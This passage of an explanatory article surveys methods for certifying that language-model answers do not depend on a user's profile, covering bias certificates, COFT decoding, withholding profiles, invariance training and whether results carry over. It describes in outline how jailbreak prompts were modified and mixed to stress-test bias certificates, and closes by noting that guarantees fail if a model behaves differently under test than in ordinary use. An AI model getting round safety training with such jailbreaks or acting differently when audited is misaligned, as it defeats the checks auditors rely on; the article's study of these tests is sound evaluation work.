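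Sometimes the auditor would do better to use the human labels alone, without the judge. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which a judge helps. When the tolerance is 5% and the true rate is 2%, a judge that catches 95% of tailored answers improves the test only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 1.2% of the others. The judges described earlier, which agreed with people on roughly 80% to 90% of verdicts, may well not meet the condition.

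In experiments on datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, the corrected test kept the rate of wrongly certified models at about the intended 5%. The paper warns that the test's approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, the case that matters most for a strict certificate. The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the labelled answers as on the rest. Labels from medical questions would be a poor guide to the judge's errors on questions about rent control.

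### Certificates for counterfactual bias

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMCert-B, a method that certifies how often a model's answers are unbiased when prompts differ only in a demographic detail. In the paper, these details describe people mentioned in the prompts rather than users, but the procedure would work for either.

A certificate depends on three choices: a distribution $\Delta$ of matched prompts, a bias detector $D$ and a model $L$. For prompts $P_1, \dots, P_s$ that differ only in the demographic group, it puts limits on

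$$\Pr_{P \sim \Delta}\big[D(L(P_1), \dots, L(P_s)) = 0\big],$$

the probability that the detector finds no bias across the answers. The method draws 50 sets of prompts, runs the model and the detector on each, and computes a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval.

In the main experiments, each certificate covered a single question with random text in front of it. One kind of prefix was 100 random tokens. Another was based on a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training. The researchers modified the jailbreak to encourage bias, mixed in instructions from a second jailbreak, and made small random changes to the result. For open models, they also added noise to the jailbreak's internal representation. The table gives results for gender, averaged over 250 unfinished sentences about professions, which the models had to complete.

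| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Certified range, random prefix | Certified range, jailbreak mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |

These models are all old now, but the table shows how much a certificate depends on the prompts. Mistral scores best without a prefix and by far the worst with the jailbreaks. An auditor of the tenant's assistant would probably care more about ordinary questions than jailbreaks, and would have to draw those questions from something close to real use.

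The ranges of 92–100% and 93–100% are about the best that 50 samples can give. With no biased answers, the lower limit is $0.025^{1/50} \approx 93\%$, so even a perfect result is consistent with bias in up to 7% of cases. Chaudhary and colleagues note that their limits changed little beyond 50 samples. Fifty samples are reasonable for telling Mistral from Claude, but far too few to certify that bias is rare.

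The detector matters just as much. For the profession sentences, it was a classifier that rates how favourably a text portrays a person. On 490 pairs of answers, it matched the majority of three human annotators 76% of the time. People agreed with 93% of its bias findings, but it caught only 50% of the pairs they considered biased. If it caught the same share in every experiment, the 7% rate of bias allowed by a clean sample would become about 14%. The researchers acknowledge that the true probability of unbiased answers is probably lower than their figures.

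For a second set of prompts, on racial stereotypes, the detector looked for phrases such as "I agree" and reported bias when a model agreed with a stereotype about one group but not another. Applied to rent control, a detector like this could miss both the warmer opening and the omission of the supply problem. It would also pass a model that refused to answer anyone, and Chaudhary and colleagues report that refusals improved several certificates for GPT-4, Claude and Llama. *Lumos* (2025), a later system for writing such specifications, also relies on an external judge for the verdict, so its certificates depend on that judge in the same way.

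### Limiting dependence while the model writes

Another approach changes how the model generates its answer. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, describe a method that runs the model on two versions of the prompt at once. In one version, a neutral marker replaces each sensitive detail. At every step the method does three things:

1. It computes the model's scores for the next token under the original prompt, $z^F$, and under the masked prompt, $z^{CF}$.
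2. It blends them: $\hat z = (1-\lambda)\,z^F + \lambda\,z^{CF}$.
3. It discards every token whose probability is below a threshold $\tau$ in either the blended or the masked version, then draws from the rest.

The chosen token goes into both versions, and the process repeats. On six bias benchmarks, COFT reduced the usual measures of bias by 30% to 55%. For example, LLaMA-2-13B's share of biased answers on one question-answering test fell from 27% to 14%. Accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, and generation was about 10% slower.

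Blending reduces the effect of a detail without removing it. Suppose the next word is either "effective" or "costly", and the model picks "effective" 80% of the time with the tenant's profile and 50% of the time with the profile masked. With $\lambda = 0.6$, about the value the researchers chose, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.55 and the probability of "effective" falls to 64%. The filter does not change this preference if $\tau$ is below 36%, because both words are then likely enough to be kept.

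COFT's formal guarantee comes from the filter. The researchers set $\tau$ using conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-out examples to choose a threshold that works at a known rate on similar new ones. They take texts whose next token is known and pick the threshold at which that token passes the filter in at least 90% of cases. The theorem guarantees the same rate for new text, but it doesn't limit the difference between the tenant's answers and the landlord's. By design, whenever any token passes the filter, the model also writes only tokens that were reasonably likely without the sensitive detail. In the researchers' tests, blending alone left less bias than the filter alone.

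The guarantee is also marginal, meaning it holds on average over all contexts. If the filter kept the correct token in 98% of ordinary contexts but only 20% of political ones, and one context in ten was political, the overall rate would be $0.9 \times 98\% + 0.1 \times 20\% \approx 90\%$. The guarantee would still hold, even though the filter usually removed the correct token in political contexts.

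The guarantee also applies to one token at a time. An answer of 256 tokens has 256 chances to fail, and a simple way to keep the total risk below 5% is to limit the risk per token to $0.05/256 \approx 0.02\%$, compared with 10% per token in the experiments. Fayyazi and colleagues mention this approach and the alternative of calibrating on whole answers, but their main theorem covers single steps and assumes that new contexts resemble the calibration texts. When no token passes the filter, which they call rare, the method writes the most probable token, and the guarantee no longer covers the written token.

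COFT can mask only what someone has marked as sensitive or a detector has found. The paper suggests using software that recognizes names and other identifiers, which might miss "supports rent control" and would probably leave "my landlord" in the question. Both versions of the prompt also continue from the same text, so if the profile has already made an opening sentence warmer, the masked version includes that sentence too.

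### Withholding the profile

If $\lambda$ were 1, the blended scores would equal the masked ones, so the original prompt would have no effect. A provider can get the same result more simply by not giving the model the profile. If the model's entire input is the tenant's question, and nothing else in the system depends on the profile, changing the profile cannot change the distribution of answers. This guarantee needs no sample, judge or tolerance. It covers tone and omissions as well as conclusions, and it holds for untested questions.

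To certify that an answer did not depend on a user's profile, an auditor needs to check that the system builds the same input for two accounts with different profiles and sends it to the same model with the same settings. Complete logs or the source code could show this, but a switch in the app's settings could not, since Jarin and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Copilot still revealed details after users had deleted their memories. The check also has to cover indirect routes, such as web searches that the assistant words using the profile.

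The wording of a question can reveal the user's situation, and so can earlier messages in the chat. A tenant who asks "How does rent control protect people like me?" will get a different answer from a landlord who asks "How much will rent control cost me?", with or without a profile. Withholding the profile therefore ensures that answers don't depend on it, but tenants and landlords may still get different information.

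User-specific weights are another exception, because removing the profile does not remove an adapter trained on the tenant's past chats. The provider would have to answer the question with the shared model, which also must not have learned about the tenant from those chats.

Withholding the profile means the assistant can no longer remember that a user is vegetarian. A provider could reduce this problem by using the profile for dinner ideas and withholding it for questions such as whether rent control lowers rents. The guarantee still holds for the second group only if the component that sorts questions cannot read the profile. If it can, it might classify the same question as personal for a supporter of rent control and impersonal for an opponent, so the decision to withhold the profile would depend on the attribute it was meant to exclude.

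### Training a model to be invariant

Ideally, a model would receive the profile and ignore it when it was irrelevant. Demir and colleagues tried to train this behaviour and found that ordinary training works against it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a second model, called a reward model, scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In their experiments, the reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white person instead of a Black person in 69.0% of comparisons, and a man instead of a woman in 73.8%.

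A constant preference of this kind would be harmless, because training compares only answers to the same prompt. But even after accounting for that preference, answers scored slightly higher under the prompt they were written for than under its counterpart. Training therefore rewards the model for writing differently for each group.

The researchers started from a small model, Qwen3-4B, which they had first trained on 10,000 conversations without demographic details. They then compared ordinary reinforcement learning with four alternatives on pairs of prompts that should get the same answer. The most successful alternative takes the answers written for a man, swaps the gendered words, and scores them under the woman's prompt next to the answers written for her. If $r$ is the reward, $y$ and $y'$ are answers to prompts $x$ and $x'$, and $\tau$ swaps the demographic words, training tries to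 reduce

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2.$$

Scoring both sets under the same prompt cancels any fixed bonus that the reward model attaches to that prompt.

After 1,000 training steps, the gap between groups on DiscrimEval, the set of decision scenarios described earlier, had grown under every method. It grew most under ordinary reinforcement learning and more slowly under the four alternatives. When training also included prompts that do call for demographic information, the two alternatives tested ended with the same DiscrimEval gap as ordinary training, although AI judges rated their written answers as more even-handed. The starting model was the most invariant but was unhelpful.

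Even if training reduced the expression above to zero, that would not certify that the model's answers are independent of a user's personal details. The expression compares average rewards, and a warm answer and a blunt one can earn the same reward. The swap also relies on words with clear counterparts, such as "she" and "he", and no list of counterparts exists for a user's views on housing.

Guarantees for single tokens are weak because small differences at each step can lead to substantially different advice. One of the less successful alternatives penalized differences between the probabilities of each next token under the two prompts. For a user asking how to reach a long-term savings goal, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence per token was only about 0.005. Yet the answer to a white user said that race has no bearing on saving, while the answer to a Black user recommended Black-led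 financial institutions, churches and community programmes.

On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, the model with ordinary training looked less biased than the starting model, but its open-ended answers got worse on all four of the judges' criteria. A certifier relying only on BBQ could have approved a model whose writing had become more sensitive to demographic details. The open-ended scores are also noisy. The three AI judges gave identical ratings 81% of the time, but most ratings were near the maximum, and agreement beyond chance was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect.

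### Whether a result carries over

A certificate applies only to the questions, wording and model that the auditor sampled, and a provider may change the wording and model within weeks. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the effects of personal details carry over. They used persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person, so their results are only indirect evidence of how users' own details affect answers. The study covered 57 attributes, including demographics, values, health and daily habits, in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model and the same model after further training.

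The researchers changed one attribute at a time, for example by switching risk tolerance between high and low, and recorded the change in the log-odds of answer A over answer B. After further training, these effects were on average between 0.76 and 4.96 times as large as in the base models, so an audit of a base model could understate the effects in the finished model almost fivefold. In OLMo-3, training strengthened the effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effects of gender in all three tasks.

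Zhou and colleagues fitted the relationship between base and trained effects on 181 questions and tested it on 45 others. A single multiplier for all attributes accounted for 64% to 79% of the squared effects on the held-out questions, depending on the model. Separate multipliers for each attribute and task improved the predictions significantly in only two of the seven pairs, by 3.1 and 1.3 percentage points.

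These figures are less reassuring than they seem because the predictions already used the base model's measured effects on the new questions. Even with that information, the typical error in OLMo-3 was about 1.0 in log-odds, enough to turn a predicted 50% into 73%. An auditor who has measured a profile's effect on 181 questions can say something about the average effect on similar questions, but little about the effect on the tenant's next question.

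Rewording the prompt did more damage. Multipliers learned afresh from the reworded prompts predicted better than the old ones in all six pairs tested. The old and new multipliers had similarities of 0.97 to 0.99, but most of that came from their shared average. With the average removed, the similarity fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt did less damage, and the old pattern was still useful in four of six pairs.

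Results from one model were of little use for another. Zhou and colleagues tried all 42 ways of borrowing one pair's multipliers for another pair. When they adjusted only the multipliers' overall size, the borrowed multipliers predicted worse than a single multiplier fitted to the new pair in 40 of the 42 cases, and significantly worse in 29. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but produced no significant benefit.

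The researchers didn't take that last null result as proof that borrowing was useless, but checked whether the confidence limits ruled out a benefit of one percentage point, a size they had chosen in advance. The limits did so in 39 of the 42 cases, so a benefit that large is still possible in the other three. An auditor could report tailoring the same way, by giving the largest effect the data allow for each attribute.

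A certificate should specify the model version, the instructions, the wording of the profile and the source of the questions, and the auditor should repeat the tests when any of these changes. Every guarantee based on sampling also depends on the model behaving the same way under test as in ordinary use. If it doesn't, the guarantee fails however large the sample is.
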